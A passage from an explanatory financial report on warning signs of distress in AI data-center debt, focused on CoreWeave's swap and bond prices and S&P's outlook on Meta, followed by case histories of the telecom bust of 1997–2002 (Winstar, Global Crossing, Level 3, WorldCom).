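
| Five-year swap price (basis points) | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 60% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 (Oracle, July 2026) | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| 1,038 (CoreWeave, mid-October) | 48% | 58% | 73% |
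| 1,314 (CoreWeave, November 25) | 56% | 67% | 81% |

CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders might well recover less than 40% in a default, because project lenders have first claim on its best contracts and newest chips. With a lower recovery, the same swap price would imply a lower chance of default.

The price of a five-year credit default swap doesn't show when investors expect trouble. If the risk is spread evenly over the five years, a default rate of 21.9% a year means about a 20% chance of default in the next twelve months. Lenders worried about liquidity therefore also look at one-year swaps. If these cost more per year than five-year swaps, investors think the risk is higher in the next year than in later years.

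Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence said that a credit default swap (CDS) price of 1,000 basis points or more is generally a sign of distress (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*). CoreWeave's CDS price passed that level in mid-October.

Swap prices can also rise when no one thinks default has become more likely. A bank that has reached its internal limit on lending to a company may buy swaps so that it can lend more, which pushes up the price if few investors want to sell them. Sellers also charge extra for taking on a risk they dislike. These factors probably explain part of the price of Oracle's swaps. It reached a record 212 basis points in July after low-cost Chinese AI models raised doubts about how profitable computing capacity would be, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. That price implies a 16% chance of default within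 five years, although Moody's analysts still considered most of the large technology companies' finances very strong.

### Ratings and S&P's warning on Meta

Rating agencies try not to change a rating for reasons that might soon reverse, so ratings move much more slowly than prices. An agency often changes a rating's outlook before changing the rating itself. A negative outlook means that a downgrade is possible over the next two years, not that one is imminent (IANS, *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns*, 2026).

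S&P gave Meta a negative outlook on October 30, 2026, while keeping its rating at AA-. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*, set out the agency's forecasts:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 140 | over 225 | 252 |
| Earlier forecast ($ billion) | not given | 163 | 178 |
| Free cash flow ($ billion) | −22 | −71 | −39 |

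S&P also tracks the ratio of Meta's debt, including data center leases, to its yearly earnings, which was about 0.1 in 2025. S&P expects the ratio to pass 1.0, the level that puts the AA- rating at risk, as early as 2027 and to reach 1.3 by 2028. Meta would then have to earn 30% more than S&P forecasts to bring the ratio back to 1.0 without reducing its debt.

The outlook means that Meta has less room than before to absorb a bad year or a mistaken investment, not that it will run out of cash. If S&P lowered the rating by one notch, to A+, Meta would still be a very safe borrower.

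The two vehicles financing Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas got negative outlooks too, because their bondholders depend on Meta's payments. Beignet, the Louisiana vehicle, has already borrowed its $27 billion, so the negative outlook won't increase its interest payments. But the next vehicle that relies on Meta might have to pay more to borrow.

The vehicles also expose Meta to risk. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta put its maximum loss on the Louisiana venture at $46 billion at the end of June. This includes about $12.3 billion of initial lease commitments and a guarantee with a threshold of about $28 billion, which declines over time. Most of that isn't debt today, but if Meta left the site, a large guarantee payment could add to its borrowing just as S&P was deciding whether to downgrade it.

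S&P changed its outlook after the market had reacted. The extra yield on bonds backed by data centers with hyperscaler tenants was already high in late September, and less than two weeks after the change it was well below that level. An investor who relied on S&P for a first warning would have received it after the worst of the sell-off.

A rating change matters most when a contract depends on it. A downgrade can require a company to post collateral, as it can for AEP Ohio's data center customers, or let lenders demand early repayment. An analyst should count how many notches separate the company from each trigger. A company rated BBB- would fall to junk after a one-notch downgrade, while Meta would have to fall seven notches.

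### Room under covenants

A coverage ratio of 1.50 against a minimum of 1.35 leaves 10% headroom, meaning that cash available for debt payments could fall by 10% before the borrower breached the covenant. Headroom equals 1 − (minimum ratio ÷ actual ratio). The hypothetical vehicle described earlier had a ratio of 1.357 against the same minimum, which left only 0.5% headroom.

Headroom can shrink several quarters before a company misses a payment, so it is one of the most useful signals for lenders who receive the figures. Outsiders usually see only a statement that the company is in compliance and, if it has published the loan agreement, the required minimum. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave says it is in compliance and has disclosed no case of lenders cutting off a project's cash.

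A borrower's compliance with its loan terms can be misleading when lenders have changed the tests. CoreWeave had no breach to report on its DDTL 3.0 loan at the start of 2026 partly because its lenders had postponed the first coverage tests. A postponement may mean only that a building is late, but a second or third postponement on the same loan deserves an explanation.

### Warnings in the accounts

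#### Interest and free cash flow

Interest cover is operating income divided by interest. CoreWeave's forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026 imply cover between 0.65 and 0.81, although this understates the cash available to pay interest because depreciation reduces operating income without using cash. Cover can look too healthy while a company is building, since accounting rules let it add interest on unfinished data centers to their cost instead of reporting it as an expense.

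It also helps to compare interest with revenue, because a rise in interest's share of revenue would be more worrying than a rise in the total. Net interest was 24% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026). Quarterly interest then more than doubled, from $388 million at the end of 2025 to $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it was still 23% of revenue. The company's revenue has so far kept up with its debts.

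Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, is a poor warning sign on its own because almost every company in the buildout has a deficit. Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to Axios, and Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026). Both could reduce their deficits by building less, but CoreWeave, whose third-quarter deficit was about twice its revenue, has contracts that oblige it to keep building. A more useful signal is whether a company already has committed funding for the next year's deficit.

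#### Debts falling due and bills paid late

Debt due within two years gives an earlier warning than the twelve-month test, since a company whose debt is due in 18 months can still choose when to refinance. CoreWeave disclosed the principal due in 2027 in its accounts for 2025, although the amount has more than doubled since. The two-year total can exaggerate the danger if much of it is project debt that customers' payments will cover.

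Paying suppliers more slowly is a classic sign of a cash shortage. If a company buys $3 billion of goods and services a quarter and owes suppliers $1.5 billion, it takes about 45 days to pay. If it owes $2.5 billion on the same purchases, it takes about 75. But a large delivery of chips in the last week of a quarter also raises this figure, because the bill isn't due yet. Vendor financing can hide a real slowdown by turning unpaid bills into debt, so analysts should look at unpaid bills and vendor financing together.

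#### Credit lines and prepayments

Companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines while they still can. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009), in *Empirical Analysis of Corporate Credit Lines*, found that Spanish companies that later defaulted had used more of their credit lines for years beforehand. But healthy companies also do this in a panic, as in March 2020, when many drew large amounts as a precaution and later repaid them. CoreWeave's $1.2 billion draw in the third quarter could be a normal way to pay for equipment before a new loan closes. It would be more worrying if the balance stayed high after that loan arrived.

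Heavy reliance on prepayments, like CoreWeave's in the third quarter, is harder to interpret, because early payments from customers trying to secure scarce chips are also a good sign for demand. Analysts should also watch for prepayments that become refundable. CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion out of deferred revenue in the third quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors found that it had already moved $1.3 billion out in the first. By the end of June, the $1.3 billion was no longer among CoreWeave's liabilities to customers, and the company hasn't disclosed where it went.

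### Chip rents, building sites and customers

Operating signals can give the earliest warning because long contracts delay the effect of operating changes on cash. Suppose the market rent for a neocloud's chips falls by 30% and a quarter of its contracts end each year. Its revenue from those chips would fall by only 7.5% in the first year, so an analyst who watched rents would have more than a year's warning before most of the decline appeared in the accounts.

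Rent comparisons are useful when they track the same model of chip on contracts of similar size and length. Quotes for small, short rentals can fall sharply without hurting a company that sells large contracts. In *$2 H100s* (2024), the technology entrepreneur Eugene Cheah reported that Nvidia H100 chips that once rented for $8 an hour were available for less than $2. But CoreWeave's revenue rose more than eightfold that year, and it later re-rented a batch of H100s at close to the original price. In late 2026, CoreWeave's rents were rising, even for older chips.

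Shorter contracts can be a warning or a sign of strength, depending on the price. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million per megawatt a year on shorter contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A three-year contract at $40 million would bring in $120 million per megawatt, slightly more than five years at $22.5 million, and CoreWeave could then rent the chips out again. Lenders may still prefer the longer contract because it runs for as long as their loan. Contracts that became both shorter and cheaper would be a much clearer warning, because they would suggest that customers had more bargaining power than the provider.

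Utilization, the share of capacity in use, is hard to interpret under take-or-pay contracts, which account for 98% of CoreWeave's revenue. A customer that leaves half its chips idle still pays for all of them, so the neocloud's revenue looks healthy until the contract ends. Lenders would learn more from how much customers use of the capacity they pay for, but neoclouds rarely publish that figure.

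Construction delays are easier to see from outside, because companies announce power targets. CoreWeave expects to have more than 1.85 gigawatts active at the end of 2026, up from more than 850 megawatts a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Missing that target would matter most if the late sites were close to the date when customers could cancel. A delay can also make the accounts look better for a while, because the company spends less on equipment. Nebius lowered its 2026 outlook because of partners' delays even as its revenue grew 571%, Prior reported.

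Lenders look at customer concentration to judge how much income a borrower could lose through one customer's decision. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders. But Microsoft is much less likely to miss a payment than most of the companies that could replace it. A neocloud that replaced half of its Microsoft revenue with contracts from unprofitable model developers would look more diversified but might be riskier. Analysts should therefore consider each large customer's finances and the time left on its contract as well as its share of revenue.

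### CoreWeave and its landlords, from November 2025 to December 2026

In June 2026 the landlord Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a North Dakota data center that CoreWeave will use. Investors had wanted 10% for the same project in November 2025. Applied Digital owes the money and repays it with CoreWeave's rent, although *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026), which reported the change, described it as a fall in CoreWeave's own borrowing costs.

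Anyone who put those figures in a series with the 15% and 16% of October and November would conclude that CoreWeave's borrowing costs had fallen by nearly a third and then more than doubled. In fact CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds paid 9.625% in the same month that Applied Digital borrowed at 7%. Comparing each type of debt with itself gives a different picture:

| Debt | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
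| Applied Digital's bonds for a CoreWeave site | About 10% (November 2025) | 7% (June 2026) |
| CoreWeave loans secured by chips and Meta contracts | 2.25 points above benchmark (March 2026) | 3 points above benchmark (December 2026) |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bond due in 2032 | 9.625% (June 2026) | Above 15% (October 14), above 16% (November 6) |

The cost of the secured loans rose by 0.75 percentage points over nine months, while the yield on the unsecured bond rose by more than six percentage points in less than five months. Most of the increase therefore came from what investors charged for relying on the parent company. Banks began marketing the December loan at a yield of at least 7.6%, less than half that of the unsecured bond, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

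Loans secured by chips can still be expensive. DDTL 5.5 had weaker customers and shorter contracts than the March loan and cost much more, so comparing the two would exaggerate how much lenders' attitudes changed over the summer.

Landlords' debt fell much less than CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in the autumn. The average junk bond from a data center company fell from 101 cents on the dollar in June to nearly 95 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes. At 95 cents, a 7% bond with five years left yields about 8.2%, little more than a point above its original yield. The average includes landlords with safer tenants than CoreWeave, but even a landlord that depends on CoreWeave has some protection, because CoreWeave must pay rent to keep serving its customers. If it stopped paying, the landlord could look for another tenant.

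In the last week of November the 2032 bond fell as low as 71.75 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 17.8%. By December 3 it had recovered to 79.25 cents, a yield of about 15.3%, and the price of CoreWeave's five-year swaps had dropped by more than two percentage points in a week, 金融界 reported. The swaps still cost more than twice as much as in June. The main news about CoreWeave that week was strong investor demand for its new Meta-backed loan.

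The signals suggest that CoreWeave's problem was funding rather than demand. Chip rents and contracted revenue were rising while it was losing access to the unsecured bond market. This pattern is typical of a liquidity problem, but it doesn't prove that the company is solvent, since today's rents depend on a chip shortage that may end before its debts are repaid. Bond pricing was a useful warning even if investors overestimated the chance of default, because a company that would have to pay 16% to issue bonds has effectively lost that source of cash.

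### How well prices and ratings predict default

Ratings are good at sorting companies into broad groups by default risk. In S&P's long-run records, about one in 300 companies rated AA defaulted within five years, compared with about one in six rated B and nearly half of those rated CCC or lower. S&P rates CoreWeave's 2032 bond B.

Credit ratings can be slow to warn of trouble. Enron still had investment-grade ratings four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. *Credit Ratings and Credit Risk* (Hilscher and Wilson, 2017) found that a simple model using public accounts and share prices predicted corporate failures better than ratings did. However, ratings did capture how exposed a company was to conditions that cause many companies to default together. That exposure matters for AI companies because they share many customers and lenders.

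Credit default swap prices usually move before credit ratings do. *The Relationship Between Credit Default Swap Spreads, Bond Yields, and Credit Rating Announcements* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2004) found that about half of Moody's negative outlooks, and more than two-fifths of its downgrades, involved the quarter of companies whose swap prices had recently risen the most. Prices didn't move much after Moody's announced a negative outlook, which suggests that investors already knew most of what was in it. S&P's warning on Meta fits that pattern. But downgrades are rare, so most sharp rises in swap prices aren't followed by one.

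Market prices are much less reliable as estimates of how likely default is. In *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005), the same three researchers compared the default rates implied by bond prices with the rates at which companies had actually defaulted:

| Moody's rating | Implied default rate per year | Actual rate per year | Implied ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.28% | 0.13% | 9.8 |
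| Baa | 2.38% | 0.47% | 5.1 |
| Ba | 5.07% | 2.40% | 2.1 |
| B | 9.02% | 7.49% | 1.2 |
| Caa and lower | 21.30% | 16.90% | 1.3 |

The difference is mostly the premium investors charge for taking risk, which makes safe companies look far more likely to default than they are. If Oracle's swap price overstated its risk as much as the average Baa bond did, the 16% chance of default over five years would fall to about 3%.

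The same correction lowers the estimated default risk much less for CoreWeave. Its swap price on November 25 implied a default rate of 21.9% a year, close to the figure for the weakest group. Dividing that rate by 1.3 still leaves a 57% chance of default within five years, more than three times S&P's historical rate for companies rated B.

That 57% is probably too high, because what investors charge for risk varies widely and late November was a bad time for AI debt. Berndt, Douglas, Duffie and Ferguson (2018) found in *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* that the typical charge, relative to expected losses, had varied by a factor of more than ten, with peaks in 2002, 2008–09 and 2011. CoreWeave also had more contracted revenue than most companies with such high swap prices. But it must borrow so much in 2027 that investors had good reason to think it riskier than its rating implied. A fair estimate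 is somewhere between one in six and 57%, and the research doesn't support a much narrower range.

*In Search of Distress Risk* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2008) found that accounting data and market prices together predicted company failure better than accounting data alone. Companies with more debt, lower profits, less cash and falling share prices were more likely to fail. This research does not cover companies that borrow against AI chips, but it supports looking for several kinds of warning at once.

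### Levels that should prompt questions

The 1,000-basis-point level for swaps is a common market convention. The other thresholds in this table are rules of thumb, and a company that crosses one may have a good explanation.

| Signal | Level that should prompt questions | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured bond spread | 10 points above Treasuries, or up 3 points in three months | Investors expect the company to sell many more bonds |
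| Five-year swap price | 1,000 basis points, or double the price three months earlier | Banks are hedging loans and few investors will sell swaps |
| One-year swap price | Higher than the five-year price | One-year swaps rarely trade |
| Secured loan spread | Up 1 point on a similar loan | The new loan has weaker customers or shorter contracts behind it |
| Rating | Negative outlook within two notches of a contract trigger | The company is far above any trigger, like Meta |
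| Covenant headroom | Below 10% | A site is late but its customer has agreed to wait |
| Interest cover | Below 1.0, with interest taking a growing share of revenue | Depreciation on new chips reduces operating income but takes no cash |
| Free cash flow | A deficit larger than the next year's committed funding | The company can stop building when it chooses |
| Debt due within two years | More than unrestricted cash plus the cash projects should release | Customer contracts will repay most of it |
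| Time taken to pay suppliers | 15 days longer than a year earlier | A large delivery arrived just before the quarter ended |
| Credit line | More than half drawn for two quarters running | The company borrowed as a precaution in a market panic |
| Customer prepayments | More than half of operating cash flow | Customers are competing for scarce chips |
| Chip rents | Down 20% in six months for the same chip and contract length | The quotes come from small, short rentals |
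| Utilization | Below 90% of capacity that is ready to use | New capacity has just opened |
| Construction | More than 90 days late | The customer has signed a later delivery date |
| Customer concentration | Over half of revenue from one customer with less than two years left on its contract | The customer is strong and has already begun to renew |
| Contract renewals | Shorter and cheaper than the contracts they replace | Customers are paying more for shorter terms |

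## How telecommunications companies ran out of cash

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to build networks years before they had the customers to fill them, much as AI companies are doing now. The boom began around 1997 and collapsed in 2000. By the middle of 2002, many of the companies were bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest. Level 3 survived, though it also had billions of dollars of debt and large losses.

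### Why they built so much

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Investment had begun to rise a few years earlier, but the Act gave start-ups a legal right to enter a very large market, and investors were eager to fund them. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to the new rules and to rapid changes in technology. Forecasts of the industry's future became very uncertain and turned out to be badly wrong.

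Internet traffic doubled about every 100 days for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and the figure was widely repeated. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, kept using it long afterwards, and the US Commerce Department published it in 1998. That year Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was only doubling each year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by almost 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16.

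Companies also built in the same places. A consultant told Gerena, who wrote about the bust for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company in Washington, D.C., was laying fiber next to cable a competitor had laid a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging. If ten companies each expect to win a fifth of a market, they will build twice the capacity it needs, even if their forecast of total demand is right.

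Extra strands of fiber cost little once a trench was open, so companies had good reason to bury more than they needed at first. Equipment makers then found ways to send dozens of colors of light down a single strand. If the industry laid four times as much fiber and each strand could carry 40 times as much traffic, capacity would grow 160-fold. Traffic that doubled every year for four years would grow only 16-fold, so nine-tenths of the new network would be empty even if the old one had been full.

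Merrill Lynch estimated in 2001 that the US was using less than 3% of its fiber capacity, measured as the traffic the fiber could carry with the best equipment. The share would be higher if measured by the number of strands in use. Capital spending by US network operators reached about $118 billion in 2000, according to the trade association USTelecom, and had fallen to about half that by 2003.

The trade press article *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's debt at $650 billion in about mid-2001. Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry owed nearly $1 trillion. The two figures probably cover different groups of companies, since lenders are unlikely to have advanced another $350 billion in the intervening year.

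### How they paid for it

Junk bonds supplied much of the newer companies' money. Many were discount bonds, which pay no cash interest for the first several years. The borrower instead adds the interest to what it owes. A company that raised $100 million this way at 12%, compounded twice a year, would owe $179 million after five years and would then have to pay $21.5 million a year in cash. Level 3's discount debt grew by $27 million in the first three months of 2002, according to a quarterly report from Level 3 Communications (2003). Such bonds suited a company that was still building its network, as long as revenue came in before the interest payments were due.

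Banks made loans secured by the networks and attached covenants. Most start-ups had no profits, so some covenants required a minimum level of revenue rather than profit.

Equipment makers offered vendor financing to win sales. By the end of 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of loans and guarantees, Nortel about $3 billion and Cisco more than $2 billion. A supplier that lends a customer $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make can report a $40 million profit at once, but it is $60 million short of cash until the customer repays. If the customer fails and the equipment has no resale value, the supplier never gets that $60 million back.

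Carriers also sold one another long-term rights to use their fiber, often for cash up front. According to Tech Monitor, Level 3's communications business reported $395 million of what it called cash revenue in the third quarter of 2001, but only $319 million of revenue under accounting rules. The rules spread the revenue from some of these sales over 5 to 20 years.

Some of the sales were swaps. Two carriers would each sell the other, say, $100 million of capacity, which left both with the same amount of cash. Yet each could report $100 million of revenue and, by treating its own purchase as an investment, record most of the cost in later years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later accused Qwest, another carrier, of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue, partly through swaps. Qwest paid $250 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

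### How the money stopped

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. This barely raised telecommunications companies' interest payments on existing debt, because most of their bonds had fixed rates. Level 3 had $1.125 billion of bank debt at the end of 2001. A rise of 1.75 percentage points on a floating-rate loan of that size costs about $20 million a year, a small amount compared with the $1.86 billion Level 3 spent on its network and other equipment in the first half of 2001.

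Telecommunications companies ran out of cash mainly because it became much harder to raise new money. The Nasdaq share index peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. During 2000, the average junk bond's yield rose from about 5 percentage points above Treasuries to about 9, and investors became very reluctant to buy new telecommunications bonds. Many companies had planned to sell more bonds or shares to complete their networks, and were left with half-built networks they could not afford to finish.

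Higher interest rates probably contributed to this change, but it is hard to say how much, because investors were also learning that traffic had fallen far short of the forecasts and that several companies had built on the same routes.

The carriers' revenue also fell, because they were one another's customers. Level 3 earned $216 million from up-front sales of fiber in the first half of 2001 and nothing from them in the first half of 2002 (Level 3 Communications, 2002). Prices for capacity were falling quickly because companies that needed cash sold theirs for whatever buyers would pay.

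The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in January 2001, before most of the large failures. It cut its rate to 4.5% on April 18, the day Winstar filed for bankruptcy, and the rate had fallen to 1.75% when Global Crossing filed the following January. Lower rates did not help companies once lenders stopped expecting them to repay. By around June 2001, telecommunications companies had defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year.

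### Winstar: a supplier that was also the lender

Winstar sold telephone and internet service to businesses over radio links. In October 1998 Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line to build a network, and in return Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes in detail how the partnership went wrong.

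In May 2000, Winstar used a new bank loan and other money to repay the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent then opened a second credit line, from which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time. The new terms were dangerous for Winstar because if its loans from Lucent passed $500 million, Lucent could send a "refinance notice" telling it to find the money elsewhere. Winstar also had to hand over to Lucent any increase in its bank loan.

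Lucent needed sales to meet its quarterly targets. Winstar bought on average eight times as much Lucent equipment in the last month of a quarter as in other months. In September 2000 Lucent threatened to withhold payment for about $65 million of construction work, and Winstar agreed to buy $135 million of software. The bankruptcy court found that less than $20 million of the software had any value to Winstar. The purchases pushed Winstar over its limit on capital spending and over the $500 million threshold.

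Lucent could now have sent the notice, which the bankruptcy court called "a financial death knell." It waited until December 7, when Winstar had received a $200 million loan from Siemens and $270 million from private investors. Winstar asked to keep at least half of the Siemens money, but Lucent refused and threatened to stop lending. Keeping the money anyway would have put Winstar in default on its agreement with Lucent and, as a result, with its banks. Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million the same day.

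Lucent's last refusal came in March 2001, when it declined to pay a Winstar subsidiary $62 million because it had never issued a written order for the work. The subsidiary was building much of the network as Lucent's subcontractor. Winstar borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent's bill, and Lucent paid the subsidiary, so Lucent was in effect lending Winstar the cash to pay Winstar's own construction crews. Lucent had paid the subsidiary about $325 million this way by October 2000.

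Winstar cut 2,000 jobs, halted its expansion and then missed $75 million of interest payments. It filed for Chapter 11 on April 18, 2001, with debt that Moody's put at about $6.3 billion, and sued Lucent for $10 billion, according to CNN Money's *Winstar files bankruptcy* (2001). Lucent called the lawsuit frivolous and said Winstar was the one in default.

The courts later sided mostly with Winstar. They found that Lucent had broken the construction contract by refusing to pay, because it had paid without written orders for nearly two years. But the bankruptcy court also found that Winstar was already insolvent in December 2000. The $62 million might have covered most of the missed interest, but Winstar would have needed more money within months. If Lucent had paid, Winstar would probably still have failed, but later.

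### Global Crossing: cash it couldn't use

Global Crossing began in 1997 with a plan for a cable under the Atlantic and went on to build a network linking 27 countries. It never reported an annual profit. When it filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002, it owed creditors about $12.4 billion, CBS News reported.

The company still held about $1.52 billion in cash four weeks later, according to a statement from Global Crossing (2002). But $492 million of this belonged to Asia Global Crossing, a separate subsidiary, and $327 million was in other restricted accounts, which left about $700 million. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on $12.4 billion comes to about $1 billion a year, so the unrestricted cash would have covered around eight months of interest, not counting any operating losses.

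Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, had offered to invest $750 million on the condition that the company file for bankruptcy (CNN Money, 2002). Without a bankruptcy, much of their money would have gone to existing lenders. New investors in an overindebted company usually want the old creditors to accept losses first.

Waiting cost Global Crossing's creditors money. They rejected an offer in May, and in August a judge approved the sale of 61.5% of the company to the same two investors for $250 million. That price valued all of the company's shares at about $407 million, less than 1% of their $50 billion peak. The company's financial adviser testified that it had received only three credible bids and that the continuing collapse of the business had frightened bidders, according to CRN's *Bankrupt Global Crossing Being Sold For $250 Million*.

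According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asia Global Crossing Files for Bankruptcy*, Global Crossing's Asian subsidiary had to settle $266 million of overdue bills with two suppliers and raised $120 million by selling its share of three joint ventures, but it still filed for bankruptcy in November 2002.

### Level 3: time to wait

Level 3 was also building a large fiber network on borrowed money. In mid-2001 it had $3.2 billion of cash and could draw another $650 million from its banks, according to Light Reading's *Level 3 Earnings Disappoint*. It had raised most of this money before the junk bond market closed.

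Level 3 also had years before most of its debt fell due. At the end of 2001 it owed $6.1 billion, of which about $4.7 billion was unsecured bonds and notes maturing between 2008 and 2010, according to an investor's analysis, *Level 3 Comunication LVLT*. Most of the rest was bank debt. In early 2002 the company negotiated a later due date for the mortgage on a New York building, which it had decided not to finish because the city already had too much space of that kind (Level 3 Communications (2002)).

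Level 3 used the time to cut spending. Its capital spending fell from $1.86 billion in the first half of 2001 to $28 million a year later. The second figure includes a $114 million reduction because Level 3 had settled old construction bills for less than it expected. Without that reduction, spending would have been $142 million, still a fall of more than 90%. Over the same period, earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation went from a loss of $207 million to a profit of $127 million. Level 3 could cut capital spending because most of its network was finished and managers had decided to tie most new spending to expected revenue.

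Level 3's operations and capital spending together used about $118 million of cash in the first quarter of 2002. A $119 million tax refund lowered that figure, but Level 3 also raised it by reducing what it owed suppliers by $165 million, so the quarter is a reasonable guide to how fast the company was using cash. At that pace, the $1.5 billion it held at the end of 2001 would last about three years.

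Level 3 also took advantage of the low prices of its bonds to reduce its debt. In autumn 2001 it was prepared to spend up to $654 million buying back debt at a large discount, and it expected this to save more than $200 million a year in interest. In the second quarter of 2002 it exchanged about 9.2 million new shares for debt with a face value of $140 million (Level 3 Communications' *Form 8-K* (2002)). The shares were worth about $27 million at the July 5 share price.

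Under a loan covenant, Level 3 could draw the remaining $650 million from its banks only if its 2002 revenue reached $2.3 billion, compared with $1.53 billion in 2001. It bought CorpSoft, a software reseller with $1.1 billion of yearly revenue, for $89 million. In Light Reading's *Is Level 3 Next?*, Robertson Stephens analyst James Friedland said the only reason for the purchase was to avoid breaching the covenant. Level 3 then agreed to buy a second reseller, Software Spectrum, which had $1.3 billion of revenue but earned only $24 million before interest, taxes and depreciation. The purchases could satisfy the covenant, but they would add little cash for repaying the banks.

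#### The new money in July 2002

On July 8, 2002, Level 3 sold $500 million of ten-year notes at 9% interest. Longleaf Partners bought $300 million, and Berkshire Hathaway and Legg Mason bought $100 million each, CNN Money (2002) reported. The notes ranked behind all of Level 3's other debt, but holders could convert them into shares at $3.41 each, compared with a market price of $2.89 at the time (Level 3 Communications' *Prospectus Supplement* (2002)). Berkshire's Warren Buffett said that "liquid resources and strong financial backing" had become scarce in telecommunications, according to Fox News' *Warren Buffett others invest 500m in Level3*.

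The sale reassured other lenders. The price of Level 3's bank debt rose by about 10 cents to 68–70 cents on the dollar, according to GlobalCapital's *Level 3 Gets Boost From New Funds*. Buyers at that price still saw a serious risk that lenders with first claim on the network would lose money. The deal also didn't show that ordinary investors were ready to lend again, since Level 3's chairman, Walter Scott, sat on Berkshire Hathaway's board.

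The money probably mattered less to Level 3's survival than the maturity dates of its bonds. It was enough to cover about another year at the rate Level 3 was using cash in early 2002, and the company wanted it mainly to buy struggling competitors.

### What separated the three

| | Winstar | Global Crossing | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $6.3 billion (April 2001) | $12.4 billion (January 2002) | $6.0 billion (March 2002) |
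| Cash | Could not pay $75 million of interest | About $0.7 billion unrestricted (February 2002) | $1.5 billion (December 2001) |
| Last large source of money | Supplier that stopped paying | Investors who required bankruptcy | Investors willing to rank last |
| Spending | Halted expansion weeks before filing | Still building and losing money | Cut by more than 90% in a year |
| Outcome | Bankrupt, April 2001 | Bankrupt, January 2002 | Survived |

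Level 3 and Winstar owed similar amounts, but only Level 3 survived. Its accounts at the end of March 2002 showed liabilities $65 million greater than its assets. It lasted because it had raised cash early, could stop building and had no large bond to repay for six years. If its $4.7 billion of unsecured debt had matured in 2002, it would almost certainly have failed too.

Winstar depended on a supplier that was itself under pressure and could cut off Winstar's cash. Longer-term loans would have helped Winstar for a while, but its business would also have had to improve. Level 3's business did improve, and it also had wealthy backers.

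### Liquidity, solvency and fraud

None of these companies was clearly a sound business that failed only because it ran short of cash. Winstar was insolvent months before it filed for bankruptcy. Global Crossing's chief executive, John Legere, said in *Global Crossing Files For Chapter 11*, "Ours is a balance sheet issue, not an operational one." He was right that the network could keep running, but the company owed many times what anyone would pay for it.

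The sale prices probably make the companies look more insolvent than they were when they filed for bankruptcy. They lost customers during bankruptcy, and most of the likely buyers were also short of cash. The bankruptcy court's findings suggest that Winstar had about $3 billion of assets in December 2000, yet a buyer paid only $42.5 million for the business a year later. The Third Circuit cautioned that a liquidation price does not show what assets were worth before the bankruptcy. But Winstar would have been insolvent even with $3 billion of assets, which was less than half its debt.

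WorldCom is the main case of fraud. It paid other carriers billions of dollars a year to use their lines, which was an ordinary operating cost. From 2001 its accountants recorded much of this cost as investment in equipment, which raised reported profits by spreading the cost over many years. The change also raised reported cash from operations and reported capital spending by the same amount, so the cash remaining after capital spending would have been unaffected.

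The fraud helped WorldCom keep borrowing. In May 2001, a month after Winstar failed because it couldn't raise much smaller sums, investors bought almost $12 billion of WorldCom bonds. On June 25, 2002, WorldCom admitted it had misclassified $3.8 billion of expenses, and no one would lend to it afterwards. Its bankruptcy filing on July 21 was the largest in US history at the time. Investigators eventually put the false accounting at about $11 billion.

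A company could fail without committing fraud, however. The SEC examined Global Crossing's capacity swaps and settled with three executives in 2005 over poor disclosure, without charging them with fraud. Winstar's quarter-end purchases mostly made Lucent's accounts look better, and Lucent later corrected its forecast and paid a fine. Lenders would have had earlier warning from honest accounts, but the companies would still have lacked customers for their empty fiber.

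### What creditors recovered and who got the networks

The last column below is a rough average. Lenders with collateral recovered more than unsecured ones.

| Company | Amount owed | What creditors received | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
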